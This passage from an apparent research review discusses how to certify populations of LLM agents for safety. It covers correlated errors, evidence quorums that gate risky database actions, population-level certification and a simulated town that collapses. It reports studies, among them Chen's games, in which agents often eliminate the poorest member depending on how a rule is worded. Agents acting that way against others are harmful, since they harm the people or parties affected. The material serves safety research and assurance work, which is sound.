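Here ρ is the correlation between any two agents. With ρ at 0.85, 30 agents count as 1.17 independent agents, and 1,000 count as 1.18. The count cannot exceed 1/ρ however many agents are added, just as adding drones cannot remove the shared part of the risk in the beta-factor model.

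Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, applied this to teams of 1 to 30 agents, mainly small open models, that answered maths and science questions. After debating, 30 copies of Qwen2.5-7B were equivalent to about 1.2 independent agents on hard multiple-choice questions and 1.8 on maths problems. When the copies instead reconsidered their own answers without seeing the others', they were equivalent to about six on the maths problems. Debate raised accuracy on those problems from 10% to over 26%, but reconsidering without debate raised it at least as much.

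A low effective number is not always bad, because agents that all give the right answer also count as one agent. But Bertalanič and Fortuna found a similar ceiling when they measured whether agents were right or wrong together, and that measure matters more for safety.

Their study also has one of the better extrapolation results. They let ρ change with group size according to a simple power law, fitted it to teams of two, three and five, and predicted the effective number for teams of 7 to 30. The average error was between 5% and 12%, depending on the model family. This supports using small pilots to predict how much diversity a team of 30 will have, but it is not evidence about a team of 10,000 or about rarer and more dangerous behaviour.

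Mixing three model families raised the ceiling on the multiple-choice questions from 1.2 to about 1.9. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) likewise found that mixed teams improve for longer before levelling off. But variety helps only if the added models are good enough at the job. On web research, Kim and colleagues found that mixed teams with a coordinator did 12.6 points worse than teams made up entirely of the stronger model.

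### Evidence quorums

A common safeguard is to let a group act only if enough agents agree. He and Yu (2026), in *Provenance-Isolated Epistemic Quorums*, argue that the number of agreeing agents is the wrong thing to count. In their example, the main server of a database with two replicas stops answering queries. Promoting a replica restores the service if the main server has crashed, but if it is still running and the network has cut it off, there are then two main servers accepting conflicting changes.

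If a hundred agents read the same failed query, they have only one piece of evidence. They may all conclude that the server has crashed, and discussion will make their views more alike without adding evidence. A separate management connection to the server would provide new evidence, even if only one agent read it.

He and Yu require a quorum of evidence sources that can't all fail for the same reason. These sources include the query, the management connection and a separate record of which server is in charge. If an action needs support from k such sources, the system can tolerate k − 1 faulty ones. A small conventional program checks the evidence and keeps a list of every fault that could still explain it. The program permits a change only if it would be safe under all of those faults. Otherwise it runs further checks that alter nothing.

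In a pilot with 40 cases, strict checking alone blocked every unsafe action but also all 19 repairs that should have gone ahead. The full system also let no unsafe action through, as long as its assumptions held, and its further checks gave it a way to resolve doubtful cases. However, He and Yu labelled all the test cases themselves, and the system protects only against faults that an operator has listed in advance.

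This part of the safety case does not depend on the number of agents, which makes the approach attractive for certification. An action needs the same amount of evidence whether there are ten agents or a thousand. The developer would still have to test whether the checking program can handle proposals from a thousand agents.

### Certifying a population

Proposals for certifying software agents often consider one agent at a time. In *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, Tuan and Sanyal (2026) describe a certificate that lists an agent's permitted actions, subject areas, safety properties, applicable regulations and level of autonomy. The certificate does not limit how many copies may run at once. In a trial at a Vietnamese bank, their agent missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list because a faulty rule removed the accents from names. Every copy would have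 followed the same rule, so a bank running more copies would have missed matches like these at a faster rate.

Three other proposals treat the population as what should be certified. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) built a simulated town where agents move about, use tools, remember past events and vote on rules. They ran five versions for 15 days with the same roles and starting conditions. Four versions each used a different model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini), and the fifth mixed them.

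The outcomes ranged from stable government to the collapse of the whole population, and the differences were visible within a week. Agents in the mixed town also behaved differently from agents running the same model in a single-model town. Akkil and colleagues conclude that safety analysis should cover the whole deployed system. Each town ran only once, with live news and weather as inputs, so chance may explain some of the differences. The comparison did not vary the number of agents.

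*Institutional Red-Teaming* (Chen, 2026) uses more repetition and a much simpler setting. Three agents with unequal resources decide how much to give towards a shared target. If they fall short, a rule determines who is eliminated. Chen changed only this rule, in 33,924 games with seven models.

Changing the rule shifted the average share of agents eliminated by 22 to 58 percentage points, depending on the model. The rule that eliminated the fewest agents with one model could eliminate the most with another. When the rule eliminated the richest agent, Gemini 3 Pro groups lost 9% of their members, their smallest loss under any rule, but Claude Haiku 4.5 groups lost 58%, their largest.

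The wording of the rule also affected who bore the loss. With GPT-5.1, the poorest agent was the victim in 22% of games when the rule did not name who would bear the loss, and in 81% when it did, although the payoffs were identical. Chen would therefore certify a set of rules for one population in one setting, and repeat the tests for each new deployment. Every game had three agents, so the results cannot show whether a rule that is safe for three agents is also safe for thirty. Group size would be a natural addition to the list of things that trigger a new test.

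In *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems*, Li, Fiaschi and colleagues (2026) consider agents whose developers keep their designs secret. A regulator publishes some reference agents, and each developer tests only against those. Requiring each agent to be safe alongside the reference agents is not enough, because two agents that pass can still be unsafe together. Suppose the agents are points on a map, and a group is safe if no two are more than 10 metres apart. Two agents on opposite sides of a single reference agent, each 10 metres from it, would both pass but be 20 metres from each other.

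The researchers call an agent "future-proof" if it is safe with every group that is itself safe with the reference agents. With a single reference agent, only that agent qualifies. Adding reference agents makes the basic test harder to pass but allows more agents to qualify as future-proof, because they have to be safe with fewer groups. The paper also applies the theory to a line of braking vehicles and to robots finding paths through a warehouse.

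The guarantee is mathematical and covers groups of any size, including any number of copies of one design, which is a strong condition. If each agent uses 1% of a shared online service, 100 copies can work together but 101 overload it, so the design isn't compatible with itself. The regulator would have to include a maximum number of agents in the definition of the setting. Language-model agents appear in the paper only as a reason such tests are needed. They would be hard to fit into its theory, which requires a list of every outcome that a given group could plausibly produce.

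### Where the comparison with robots fails

Full-size trials are much cheaper with software. Itkin estimates that simulating a society of 1,000 language-model agents costs tens of dollars and takes tens of hours. At $50 a run, 300 runs would cost $15,000, and several could run at once. A developer could therefore test the full group in an isolated copy of its working environment before approving even a small group for real use. Such a trial can use the actual agents, whereas a drone simulator has to imitate the drones.

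Cost still limits what researchers do. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia timed only one group of 1,000 GPT-4 Turbo agents, and left Claude 3 Opus out of their comparison of group sizes because it was too expensive. Itkin's cheaper method replaces each agent with a simple formula fitted to a few hundred or a few thousand of the language model's answers. The method becomes more accurate in larger groups if all the agents respond to the same overall figure, such as an inflation rate, but not necessarily if they respond mainly to their neighbours.

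For software agents, the nearest equivalent of physical density is the number of other agents whose messages each one reads. In the experiments on agreement, every agent read every other agent's opinion, so this number rose with N. Letting each of 1,000 agents read only 20 others would separate the effect of group size from that of density, much as spreading drones over a larger field does.

Groups of language-model agents are also easier to enlarge than drone swarms. An operator can go from ten agents to 10,000 by changing one setting, without buying machines or finding pilots, so the software that starts the agents should enforce the limit on their number. Stopping agents is often safer than stopping drones, which can fall on people, but a group that halts halfway through moving a database can leave it unusable.

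How easily tests can be rerun also depends on whether the model stays available and unchanged. Kim and colleagues could not test Claude Sonnet 3.7 on two of their six sets of tasks because Anthropic had withdrawn it. The researchers He and Yu ran some of their tests through cloud services under model names that did not identify a fixed version. A drone's owner can keep the certified software on the drone, but a company that rents its model may find that the supplier has suddenly replaced the model behind every agent in the group.
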